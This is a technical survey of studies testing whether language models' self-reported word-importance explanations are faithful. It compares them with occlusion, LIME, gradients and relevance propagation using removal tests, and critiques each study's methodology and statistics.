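Huang and colleagues released their study in October 2023 and describe it as the first rigorous assessment of the word scores a language model gives for its own predictions. In their tests, ChatGPT's self-explanations were about as faithful as occlusion and LIME, took much less computation to produce, and were quite different from both. The results apply to the 2023 version of ChatGPT and don't carry over to current models. Self-explanations and attribution methods all seemed to disagree with one another, and much of the support for the claim that they disagree equally comes from this study.

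### One hundred film reviews

The texts came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short and medium-length film reviews with sentiment ratings from 0 (totally negative) to 1 (totally positive). Huang and colleagues split the ratings at 0.5 to get two labels and drew 100 sentences at random from the test set, averaging 18.2 words each. They stopped at 100 because running all the experiments took around half an hour per sentence, with LIME taking the longest.

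The study gave ChatGPT each sentence in two full-score prompts, one for explain-then-predict and one for predict-then-explain. Under each prompt, it compared three explanations: ChatGPT's own scores, occlusion and LIME. For all three, the prediction f(x) was the confidence ChatGPT stated in its answer.

It is unclear whether that number measures confidence in the label or how positive the review is. The prompt defines it as confidence in the chosen label, so a negative review can have the label 0 and a confidence of 0.7, as the one about the star in a coma did. But Huang and colleagues' formula for a change of label counts any number above 0.5 as positive, and they describe no conversion between the two scales. Their sample predictions don't settle which scale they used. The 0.70 for a review complaining that a story "flattens instead of sharpens" looks more like confidence in a negative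 label, while the 0.00 for one about a "hideous, confusing spectacle" looks more like a degree of positivity. If Huang and colleagues used raw confidences in their tests, they misinterpreted the numbers for some of the negative reviews.

### The five removal tests

Huang and colleagues measured faithfulness with five removal tests, which all assume that deleting an important word should change the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two of them for a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the words an explanation identifies as important are removed. It should be large, because removing everything in a complete explanation leaves little evidence for the prediction. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only those words remain, and it should be small.

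These definitions suit explanations that simply mark words. If an explanation scores every word, someone has to decide how many words to delete. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, avoid the decision by going down the ranking one word at a time and averaging over all the steps. Huang and colleagues use this version. For a text x of n words,

comprehensiveness = Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ] / (n + 1)

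sufficiency = Σ [ f(x) − f(only the top l words of x) ] / (n + 1)

where l runs from 0 to n. The other three tests are:

- *Top-word flip*: the share of reviews whose label changes after deletion of the highest-scoring word. Higher is better.
- *Flip fraction*: the share of a review's words, taken from the top of the ranking, that have to go before the label changes. Lower is better, and a review whose label never changes counts as 1.
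- *Deletion rank correlation*: Spearman's ρ between the explanation's scores and the change in the prediction when each word alone is missing. Higher is better. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) used correlations of this kind to compare LIME and SHAP with a network designed to explain itself.

Zhou and Shah also describe a sixth test, which correlates the prediction with the number of words put back into the text. Random scores did better than every real method on this test, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the test itself. Huang and colleagues leave it out.

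The invented review from earlier, in which "moving" and "wonderful" each suffice for a high score, shows how the five tests work. The score is 0.94 with both words, 0.90 with "moving" alone, 0.92 with "wonderful" alone and 0.50 with neither. Suppose one explanation ranks "wonderful" first and another ranks "moving" first:

| Test | "wonderful" first | "moving" first |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.160 | 0.153 |
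| Sufficiency | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Top-word flip | No | No |
| Flip fraction | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion rank correlation | 1 | −1 |

The two rankings are exact opposites, but four of the five tests hardly distinguish them. Only the rank correlation clearly does, and it compares the explanation with how much the prediction changes when each word is removed, which is that word's occlusion score.

### No overall winner

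These are the results for the full-score prompts:

| Prompt order and explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Top-word flip (higher) | Flip fraction (lower) | Deletion rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Explain-then-predict: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Explain-then-predict: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
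| Predict-then-explain: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Predict-then-explain: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Predict-then-explain: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

LIME is best or tied for best in six of the ten comparisons, and occlusion and the self-explanation in three each. Most of the gaps are tiny. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations perform on par with LIME and could replace it with less computation. No method was best overall in their tests of top-k lists either.

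No explanation can beat occlusion on the top-word flip, provided that f(x) measures support for the predicted label. Occlusion's top word is the one whose deletion lowers the prediction most, so if deleting any single word changes the label, deleting that one does, as Zhou and Shah prove. Deleting occlusion's top word changed the label in 18 of the 100 reviews under explain-then-predict and 14 under predict-then-explain. By this reasoning, those are the most reviews in which deleting one word could change the label. Deleting ChatGPT's own top word changed it in 16 and 7 reviews, respectively.

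These results only tentatively suggest that ChatGPT identified decisive words well when it scored them first and poorly when it scored them afterwards. The study reports no error margins, but a rate of 14% measured on 100 reviews has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of two reviews could easily be chance and a difference of seven is weak evidence.

Occlusion should also have a deletion rank correlation of 1, because the test correlates its scores with themselves, but the measured values were 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties, which they broke at random. Many occlusion scores were exactly zero, and the two lists no longer match if they order those zeros differently.

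But zeros alone would not usually lower the correlation that far. For an 18-word review in which 15 words score zero and the other three have different scores, random tie-breaking would still leave an average ρ of 0.42. With ten zeros and eight different scores, it would be 0.83. For the correlation to fall to zero, most of the non-zero scores would also have to be tied, or some other problem must have affected the calculation. Either way, we can't use this column to rank the explanations.

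### Compared with what?

Huang and colleagues report no results for random word scores, so their finding that the explanations perform "on par" is difficult to interpret. The three explanations could perform alike because all are good or because none is better than guessing. DeYoung and colleagues included random scores as a baseline in their own tests because the results of a removal test depend on the model. On the film reviews in their collection, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On a task about how two sentences relate, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, hardly more than the 0.081 for random scores.

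Zhou and Shah ran the same five tests on a version of RoBERTa, a smaller transformer, that had been trained to classify sentiment on the same collection of reviews. They tried two gradient methods, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, along with random scores:

| Test | ChatGPT, all explanations | RoBERTa, five methods | RoBERTa, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.22 |
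| Sufficiency | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Top-word flip | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Flip fraction | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.28 to 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Deletion rank correlation | −0.03 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 1.00 | 0.00 |

On RoBERTa, every method clearly beat random scores on every test, and the methods differed widely. On ChatGPT, the results for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and rank correlation were close to those of random scores on RoBERTa. The ChatGPT explanations may still have been better than random, because random scores might have done even worse on ChatGPT, and the RoBERTa tests left out reviews with middling sentiment, which are harder to classify. But without random scores on ChatGPT itself, the finding that self-explanations were "on par with LIME" doesn't show whether either method did better than random.

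Huang and colleagues make part of this comparison themselves, citing average results on RoBERTa of about 25% for the top-word flip and "about 0.5%" for the rank correlation. The percent sign is probably a misprint, since Zhou and Shah's correlations average close to 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

### Every pair disagrees

Huang and colleagues measured agreement using the measures that Krishna and colleagues had built from their interviews with data scientists. They plotted the values instead of listing them, and reported high disagreement between every pair of explanations under both prompt orders. ChatGPT's scores disagreed with occlusion and with LIME, and occlusion and LIME disagreed with each other, although both work by deleting words.

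All the comparisons use the same model, prompt, reviews and measures, which a claim of equal disagreement requires. Occlusion and LIME, the only two attribution methods compared, disagree with each other, so they can't both be right with ChatGPT alone getting it wrong. The result doesn't show that the disagreement is equally large for every pair, since "high" covers a wide range of values.

Huang and colleagues find it surprising that explanations of ChatGPT with similar faithfulness scores disagreed as badly as explanations in earlier work. There, the explanations that disagreed also had very different faithfulness scores, so the disagreement could be explained by some being better than others. However, that earlier pattern combines two studies. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between methods on an LSTM that classified news, while the large differences in faithfulness come from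 Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa. Krishna and colleagues also noticed that disagreement on tabular data was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, and suggested that it may grow with a model's complexity. If so, strong disagreement between occlusion and LIME on ChatGPT is not very surprising.

### Round numbers on both sides

Agreement may have been low simply because ChatGPT's scores were too coarse to compare. It used an average of fewer than three different values per review when it gave the scores before the label (explain-then-predict), and fewer than six when it gave the label first (predict-then-explain). For example, one 18-token review praises Ford's "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". With the scores first, ChatGPT gave "wonderful" 1, five other words 0.5, "conflicted" −0.5, and the remaining 11 tokens 0. With the label first, it used seven different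 values.

Suppose a researcher wants the top three words from the scores that came first. "Wonderful" is one of them. Krishna's measures rank scores by size and ignore the sign, so six words tie for the other two places. The software picks one of the 15 possible pairs at random, so the measured agreement with LIME depends partly on whether the words it picked are also in LIME's top three.

Occlusion scores were even coarser. Deleting a word did not change ChatGPT's stated confidence for 82.6% of words in explain-then-predict and 54.5% in predict-then-explain. At the first rate, 15 words of an 18-word review would have an occlusion score of zero. If another explanation gave the other three words the same ranks as occlusion does, its average ρ with occlusion would still be only 0.42, because random tie-breaking decides the order of the 15. Even two copies of the same occlusion scores would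 average only 0.42 if the software broke their ties separately.

Under explain-then-predict, both comparisons with occlusion were therefore likely to show high disagreement whatever the explanations were like. The remaining comparison is between the self-explanation and LIME, which fitted its regression to the same rounded numbers using far fewer copies than the standard 5,000. Running LIME twice on each review with different random copies and measuring how well the two runs agree would help show how much of the disagreement is noise, but Huang and colleagues report no such check. Their result could reflect real differences between all three explanations, or noise that lowers agreement for every pair to a similar level.

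The stated confidence barely reacted even when many words had gone. In one example, Huang and colleagues took the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." and removed its tokens one after another under the explain-then-predict prompt:

| Token removed | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "ever" | 0.90 |
| "greatest" | 0.80 |
| "family-oriented" | 0.80 |
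| "fantasy-adventure" | 0.80 |
| "One" | 0.50 |
| Full stop | 0.50 |
| "movies" | 0.50 |
| "of" | 0.50 |
| "the" | 0.50 |

After four deletions, the text is "One of the , movies ." It contains no praise, but the confidence is still 0.80. Deleting "One" causes the largest fall, 0.30, which is three times the fall for "greatest", though "One" is unlikely to be the most important word in the review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model could probably infer the missing words and treat the gaps as minor typing errors. That fits the example, since "One of the" often comes before a superlative in film reviews, and the phrase is incomplete without "One".

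The example also shows how this behaviour narrows the range of scores. The confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and no further, a total drop of 0.40. Even if the first deletion had caused the whole drop, comprehensiveness for this ten-token review would have been 0.36, assuming that ChatGPT also gives an empty text 0.50. On the same assumption, the order above yields 0.25. LIME's average on RoBERTa was 0.68, which is possible only because that model's predictions can fall much further. ChatGPT's scores had less room to differ, and long stretches without any change in confidence reduced that room further. Sufficiency also comes out worse, because putting the first few words back does little to restore the confidence.

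### Weak tests or mediocre explanations?

Huang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations that disagree so much got such similar test results. The tests may be too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones. Or all three explanations may be mediocre, and there may be a much better one that disagrees with all of them and that none of the methods found. Huang and colleagues leave the question to future work but say that the rounding gives some support to the first reason.

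The top-word flip test also supports this. No explanation can do better than occlusion on that test, yet occlusion changed the label in only 18% and 14% of reviews. If f(x) measures what the test requires, the low scores come from ChatGPT's stated confidence, not from ranking the wrong words highest.

For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, researchers could search for the missing explanation directly. Yilun Zhou, who worked on both studies, had published a way to do this with Shah a year before. The simplest version of their search tries each word in first place, keeps the one with the best result, then tries each remaining word in second place, and so on down the ranking. They usually keep many partial rankings at each step instead of one. On RoBERTa, the simplest version reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717, compared with 0.682 for LIME. The search that kept the most rankings reached 0.740,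 so LIME was not far from the best they could find.

For an 18-word review, the simplest version of the search takes about 340 calls to the model, less than twice the average of 183 that LIME used on ChatGPT. A large improvement would have shown that all three explanations were mediocre, while a small one would have suggested a problem with the tests. However, the search would also have produced many ties because the confidence scores were so coarse.

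Huang and colleagues attribute the round numbers to ChatGPT's training on human feedback, which led it to give scores like those a person might give. Few people would score a word 0.6423. The researchers speculate that round scores are less detailed but easier to understand, though they did not test this on readers. When they put finely graded scores in the prompt as examples, ChatGPT tended to copy the numbers for particular words.

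They also argue that the insensitivity is a limitation of current explanation methods, not of the model. They suggest that carefully designed studies with human participants may be necessary to judge these explanations, because a person couldn't say exactly how much one word in a sentence of twenty changes their opinion either.

The comparison with people is limited because a language model, unlike a person, has exact token probabilities. Huang and colleagues could not get these from ChatGPT, but two months after their study, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to get the log probability of each output token from its chat interface, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A researcher repeating the experiment on a model with this feature could use the label's probability as f(x), which would remove the rounding.

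It might not remove the insensitivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4o mini sorts three headlines into topics and gives two of its labels a probability that rounds to 100%. Deleting a word from such a headline could hardly change that number. The change is easier to see on a log scale. If a deletion lowers the label's probability from 99.999% to 99.99%, the probability changes by less than 0.0001, but the logarithm of the odds falls by 2.3. Researchers can compare a label with a particular rival in this way only if the rival is among the tokens that the interface returns.

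Open models don't have these restrictions. *Mind the Gap*, a later study, tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. It found that self-explanations largely match human judgement but do not fully follow the model's decision process.

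## Do open models' self-explanations match their gradients and attention?

Open models' self-explanations sometimes match their gradients and attention, mostly on short texts in which one or two words determine the label. Randl and colleagues tested this on three open models by comparing the phrases that each model named with scores from its gradients and attention weights. Other researchers have removed the words ranked as important by each kind of explanation and measured how the prediction changes, with conflicting results. In one study gradients did better than self-explanations, and in another self-explanations did better than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), at least for the first few words. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies set up their tests.

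### Food recalls and film reviews

Randl and colleagues tested Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Each model classified 200 titles of food recalls by type of hazard and 200 excerpts from film reviews by sentiment. The titles averaged 95 characters and had only one or two important words each. The film excerpts averaged 344 characters and had up to six marked passages. After a model gave its label, the researchers asked it for the most important phrases, as many as the annotators had marked.

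They compared these phrases with three sets of scores from inside the model. The first was gradient×input. The second, AGrad, multiplies each attention weight in the last layer by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then averages over the layer's attention heads. The third, their own method IGrad, estimates how much the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. They calculated Pearson's r separately for each text and plotted the distribution of the values instead of averaging them.

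| Self-explanation compared with | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | Positive correlation | Anything from an exact match to no overlap |
| Gradient×input | Positive correlation in all three models | No correlation |
| AGrad | Positive correlation for Llama 3 only | No correlation |
| IGrad | No clear trend | No correlation |

Gradient×input scores also correlated positively with the human rationales on the food recalls, but showed no correlation on the film reviews. The result is weakest for the smallest model, whose gradients were so close to zero that its scores may be mostly noise.

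The format of the explanations may account for part of the difference, as Randl and colleagues acknowledge. Every token in a phrase gets the same weight, while gradients can single out one token. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, gradient×input gives all its weight to one of them, and the model names a phrase that contains it. If the phrase is that single token, r is 1. If the phrase has two tokens, r is 0.69, and if it has six, r is 0.35, although the phrase includes the right token each time. A hazard such as "salmonella" is short, whereas the evidence in a film review is often a whole clause. Explanations of the same quality would therefore give a lower correlation on the reviews, but the format alone would not bring it down to zero.

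Randl and colleagues suggest that even the match on food recalls is indirect. In a title that mentions salmonella, experts may mark that word, and the gradients and the model's self-explanation may both give it a high score. The two sets of scores then match each other because each matches the obvious choice. If this were the only link, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with the human rationale. For example, correlations of 0.8 for the self-explanation and 0.4 for gradient×input would give about 0.32. Such a result would not show that the match is indirect, however, because a model that relies on the word "salmonella" and accurately reports it would produce the same pattern. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need texts in which the model relies on a word that people would not mark.

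The food task also shows why a match with experts is weak evidence that a self-explanation is faithful. The models did poorly on the task, with an F1 averaged over the six hazard classes of 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for film sentiment. Their self-explanations still tended to match the experts' reasons for the correct label. When a model chose the wrong label, those reasons are unlikely to have produced its choice.

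### What happened when the words disappeared

Randl and colleagues then ran a removal test, masking a fifth of the tokens at a time and asking the model for a new label after each step. They did this once starting with the most important tokens and once starting with the least important. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first run and late in the second. Tokens with equal scores were masked in random order. This affected self-explanations more than the other methods, because a self-explanation is a list of phrases, so all the tokens inside the list tie, as do all those outside it. If a 20-token title had two marked tokens, the first step of the first run would mask those two and two others chosen at random.

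On the food recalls, removing the most important tokens first changed many labels early, whichever explanation ranked the tokens. The self-explanations, human rationales and IGrad did best overall, and about equally well, even though IGrad had no clear correlation with either of the others. On the film reviews, most explanations performed similarly, though human rationales did better on the two larger models.

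Some of these results depend on how a model responds to fully masked text. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked recall title "biological", so full masking could not change the label for the 30% of titles it had already labelled that way. Gemma 7B chose "foreign bodies" for 92% of masked titles. Llama 3 usually replied that the text was missing, which changes the output without showing which words had supported the original label. The researchers also used different masks, Gemma's own token for unknown text and three hash signs for Llama 3, which may partly explain Llama 3's better results.

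The self-explanations and human rationales did better than the internal scores when the least important tokens were removed first. Randl and colleagues do not think this proves they are more faithful. Gradient and attention methods often give high scores to punctuation and other tokens that structure a sentence. A model may need these tokens to read the text, even if they have little to do with its sentiment or the hazard it describes.

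*Mind the Gap*, which extends this work to larger models, still describes lists of important words as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data. It assesses *counterfactual* self-explanations, in which the model rewrites the text to change its label, more favorably. In the earlier study, only 11% to 41% of the rewritten recall titles received a different label. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold instead of replacing it, and Llama 3 tended to replace it with "e. coli", another biological hazard. These edits targeted the important word but didn't supply evidence for a different label. On the film reviews, the two larger models' rewrites changed the label at least 94% of the time.

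Researchers can check a rewrite by running the model on it. *Mind the Gap* generates rewrites with high randomness and uses this check to keep those that change the label. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP. Larger models also seem better at rewriting. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its rewrites change its own prediction. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with human rationales.

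### Models that ignored the text

A removal test makes sense only if the model's label depends on the text. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that this often fails for open models. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets:

- *e-SNLI* has pairs of sentences, and the label says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
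- *FEVER* has claims with evidence that supports or refutes them.
- *MedicalBios* has short biographies of people in five medical occupations.

The researchers used 300 test examples from each of the first two datasets and around 100 biographies. For each text, the models listed the most important words, as many as the human rationale contained. The researchers also took the same number of top words ranked by attention weights, by plain gradients and by gradient×input. They masked each set of words and recorded the *flip rate*, the percentage of texts whose label changed.

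Masking the entire input changed none of Llama 2's labels on e-SNLI or FEVER. It changed none of Mistral's labels on e-SNLI and 1.7% on FEVER. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to label bias. Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, and the models' accuracy on that dataset was 31% to 38%, about what guessing among three labels would give. If a model returns the same label whatever the input, no choice of words can explain its decision, and even a perfect explanation gets a flip rate near zero.

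A model with label bias can still be sensitive to masking. Llama 3 also answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, but masking all the text changed 79% of its labels. On FEVER, masking all the text changed only 1.3% of its labels.

The FEVER results before fine-tuning show how label bias can make one method look better. For Mistral, masking gradient×input's top words changed 14% of labels, while masking the words in the self-explanation changed 1.7%. But masking random words changed 12%, and masking human rationales changed only 1.7%. Llama 3 had much the same pattern. Partly masked texts changed these models' labels more often than fully masked ones did, so a high flip rate was weak evidence that the masked words had mattered.

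### After fine-tuning

Earlier researchers had dealt with poor accuracy by leaving out the texts that a model misclassified. Fayyaz and colleagues object that this can discard more than half of a dataset. They kept every text and fine-tuned the models to classify better, making ten passes over the training data, which for e-SNLI and FEVER meant 5,000 examples each. Masking everything then changed 57% to 81% of labels on e-SNLI and 73% to 85% on MedicalBios, but still only 19% to 30% on FEVER. These are the flip rates for the fine-tuned models, in percent:

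| Model and dataset | Self-explanation | Plain gradients | Gradient×input | Random words | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, e-SNLI | 16 | 50 | 41 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 2, e-SNLI | 33 | 47 | 46 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3, e-SNLI | 22 | 45 | 46 | 28 | 51 |
| Mistral, FEVER | 7 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 19 |
| Llama 2, FEVER | 8 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3, FEVER | 11 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral, MedicalBios | 9 | 16 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
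| Llama 2, MedicalBios | 14 | 17 | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| Llama 3, MedicalBios | 16 | 15 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

Gradient×input beat the self-explanation in all nine rows, and plain gradients beat it in eight. Attention weights beat it in only five and tied in two. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more faithful than self-explanations.

The evidence for gradient×input's lead is strong on e-SNLI, where it changed between 39 and 75 more labels out of 300. On the other two datasets its lead was 3 to 8 percentage points, and each of those six gaps is smaller than two standard errors if the rates come from independent samples. Gradient×input led in all nine comparisons, which is some further evidence, but the three models were tested on the same texts, so these are not nine independent tests.

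On e-SNLI, the self-explanations of Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words, possibly because the models chose poorly. In one pair, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second describes ten children playing. Annotators marked "Five" and "ten", while Llama 3 named "children" and "playing". Masking Llama 3's two words leaves the contradiction in place, whereas a random choice would sometimes have included a number.

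Some of the gradients' lead may also come from the models' failure to list as many words as instructed. The test limited how many words each method could mask, but it did not compensate when a model listed too few words or words that were not in the text, a problem that Fayyaz and colleagues mention. Their comparison with human rationales on FEVER suggests that this happened. Before fine-tuning, the three models' self-explanations had an F1 of 0.21 to 0.29 with the human rationales, compared with 0.34 for random lists of the full length. A model that lists a few relevant words where annotators marked many will get a low F1 even if every word is well chosen. In the removal test, it will also mask less of the text than the other methods. The flip rates don't separate the effect of short lists from that of poorly chosen words.

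Fine-tuning may also have favoured the gradients, because it trained the models to classify, not to explain. Gradient scores are computed from the classification, so they change when the way a model classifies changes. As accuracy on FEVER rose over the ten passes, gradient×input matched the human rationales better, with correlations between accuracy and F1 of 0.70 to 0.97. The self-explanations showed no consistent trend. On e-SNLI, the F1 of Llama 3's self-explanations fell from 0.43 to 0.30, which suggests that training had harmed the model's ability to pick out the relevant words.

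For people who use a model without fine-tuning it, the most relevant results are those on MedicalBios before fine-tuning. The models were already 83% to 90% accurate there, and masking the whole text changed at least two thirds of their labels:

| Model | Self-explanation | Plain gradients | Gradient×input | Random words | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19 | 30 | 28 | 6 | 44 |
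| Llama 2 | 21 | 37 | 37 | 16 | 50 |
| Llama 3 | 37 | 27 | 29 | 5 | 41 |

On this dataset, gradients did better than self-explanations for Mistral and Llama 2, but Llama 3's own list did better than either gradient method. Its lead over gradient×input is about nine biographies, which could be chance. Even so, gradients had no advantage for Llama 3, the model whose self-explanations came closest to the human rationales.

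Fine-tuning lowered every method's flip rate on MedicalBios. For Mistral, masking the human rationale changed 44% of labels before fine-tuning and 14% after. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more cues, so they could still reach the same label from the remaining words. Similarly, in the invented review, either "moving" or "wonderful" is enough to keep the score high. The flip rate can therefore fall without the explanation getting worse.

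None of these figures measures how well the self-explanations match the gradients, and their similarity to the same human rationales only loosely limits how well they could match each other. On MedicalBios before fine-tuning, Llama 3's self-explanations had an F1 of 0.60 with the human rationales, and gradient×input had 0.46. If a text had these scores and all three word lists were the same length, the self-explanation and gradient×input could share anywhere from 6% to 86% of their words.

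### Self-explanations against relevance propagation

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports results more favourable to self-explanations. The 2026 version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, on tasks that include sentiment classification. It compares self-explanations with human rationales using Cohen's κ, and tests faithfulness with removal curves, which plot how the prediction changes as more tokens are removed. Removing the first tokens chosen by self-explanation affected the models more than removing the first tokens chosen by LRP.

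That result depends on the order in which the words were removed. LRP ranks every token, but a self-explanation lists important words, not necessarily in order of importance. Brandl and Eberle ordered the words in each self-explanation by their measured effect on the model, from largest to smallest.

Suppose a model names four words as important. Masking one of them lowers the probability of the label by 0.40, and masking any of the others lowers it by 0.02. The self-explanation's ranking takes its words from the model's answer but orders them by these measured drops. LRP ranks the same four words highest but puts the decisive one second. Removing the top-ranked word therefore lowers the probability by 0.40 for the self-explanation and by 0.02 for LRP, although both picked the same words. If the self-explained words were removed in random order, the first removal would lower the probability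 by 0.115 on average.

If a model named every word in the text, its answer would contain no information about importance, yet sorting those words by measured effect would still produce an excellent start to the curve. This procedure resembles Zhou and Shah's search for the best possible ranking, except that it is restricted to the words the model named. When Brandl and Eberle removed those words in random order instead, the curve was much flatter, so much of the advantage on the first tokens comes from the sorting.

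LRP had another disadvantage. Before a chat model receives a review, software wraps it in a template that includes markers for the beginning of the text and for whose turn it is. In Brandl and Eberle's results, part of LRP's score went to template tokens such as the begin-of-text marker. This isn't necessarily an error, because the network does use those tokens in its calculation. But they carry no information about whether a review is positive, and a model asked for important words from the review will not name them. The two explanations are therefore drawn from different sets of tokens.

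Template tokens can distort a removal curve in either direction. If they stay in the ranking, the first tokens removed under LRP may be formatting. Removing them may barely affect the label, or may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the review. If researchers leave them out, they compare only the share of the score that falls on the review, and that share can differ between models. Reporting the template's share would at least show readers how much of the explanation the comparison covers.

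Brandl and Eberle also tested only texts that the model had classified correctly. This probably helps self-explanations, because words that people would consider relevant are more likely to have driven a correct decision than a mistaken one. If a model classifies a negative review as positive, the word that caused the error may be one that neither a human reader nor the model would list. Fine-tuning had already removed many of the mistakes made by the models in Fayyaz and colleagues' later study, so the restriction explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than it might seem to.

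The two studies conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest. Fayyaz and colleagues masked a whole list at once, which made the order irrelevant but penalised lists that were too short. Brandl and Eberle's favourable result concerns the first tokens removed, where a good order matters most. The studies also used different models and different attribution methods, with gradients and attention in one and LRP in the other.

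### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair comparison would give both explanations the same opportunities:

| Condition | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of removal | All chosen words at once | Self-explained words by measured effect | One rule for both explanations |
| Length | Same limit, but self-explanations could fall short | Comparison strongest for the first tokens | Same number of words actually removed |
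| Texts | All | Correctly classified only | All, with separate results for mistakes |
| Model | Fine-tuned for the main comparison | Used as released | Both versions, reported separately |

The simplest comparison would ignore the order of the selected words. If a model names three valid words, the researcher would take the three highest-scoring words from the attribution method, mask each set together and compare the effects. Neither explanation could select template tokens or words from the instructions. If a word has several tokens, the researcher would combine their scores before ranking, so that both explanations select whole words. Both would have to explain the label the model gave, even if it was wrong.

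To compare full curves, researchers could either ask the model to rank its words and use that ranking as they use the attribution scores, or sort both lists by measured effect. The second option tests only which list contains the more influential words, because sorting replaces the original order.

Random baselines also need to match each explanation's length. Fayyaz and colleagues' random lists have the permitted length, which makes them a fair baseline for the gradients but perhaps not for self-explanations with fewer valid words. A better baseline for a self-explanation with two valid words is many random pairs from the same text. *ICE* (2026) compares explanations from two attribution methods on seven language models with matched random selections, and reports how often the explanation does better. In a third of the configurations, the explanations did worse than the random selections,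 so attribution methods can also do poorly, as self-explanations did on e-SNLI.

*ICE* also varies how words are removed, because deleting a word and replacing it damage a text in different ways. Faithfulness results differed by up to 44 percentage points between removal methods. Deletion usually made explanations look more faithful on short texts and less faithful on long ones. By comparison, the largest gap between gradient×input and a self-explanation in Fayyaz and colleagues' fine-tuned models was 25 points, measured with a single masking method.

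## How much does the prompt change the answer?

Changing the prompt can change both the label a model gives and the words it names as important. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT classified 92% of film reviews correctly when it only had to give a label, but 80% when it first had to list the most important words. Small changes in wording seem to matter less on average. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) phrased each request in up to six ways. They found little effect on Llama 2's accuracy or on how often its explanations passed a removal test, though individual explanations could still change a good deal.

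### Explaining before or after the label

Huang and colleagues took their two prompt orders, explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, from work that Camburu and colleagues published in 2018. By Huang and colleagues' account, Camburu's team trained models on labels paired with written explanations, and accuracy fell slightly whichever came first. ChatGPT's accuracy also fell, though here only the prompt changed:

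| What ChatGPT had to give | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% |
| Label, then its top words | 83% |
| Its top words, then label | 80% |

With 100 reviews, each percentage point is one review. The order made a difference of three reviews in both formats, which could easily be chance. Even if two prompts gave different labels for only three reviews, and the same prompt was right each time, three coin tosses would all land the same way a quarter of the time. The 12-point gap between the first and last rows is much less likely to be due to chance.

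ChatGPT writes its answer from left to right, so scores that come after the label cannot have influenced the label. The fall from 92% to 88%, if it is real, must come from the instructions. One possible cause is the request for scores. Another is the instruction for ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence makes sense, which is in the full-score prompts but not the label-only prompt.

When ChatGPT writes the scores first, they become part of the text it uses to choose the label. Huang and colleagues think this hurts performance because separate scores for each word summarize a review's sentiment poorly. They contrast this with mathematics, where writing out the steps first often helps. However, ChatGPT did not simply add up its scores, because the total would have led it to label the review about the star in a coma positive.

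The two full-score prompts differ in both order and wording. In the first, ChatGPT has to rate the importance of each word, and in the second, how important each word was "to your classification". It used about twice as many different scores per review with the second prompt, which could be because of either the order or the wording.

Explaining before answering can help a model get harder questions right. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 20 questions from US medical licensing exams. The model got 92% right when it reasoned before answering and 79% when it answered first and explained afterwards, a difference of only two or three questions.

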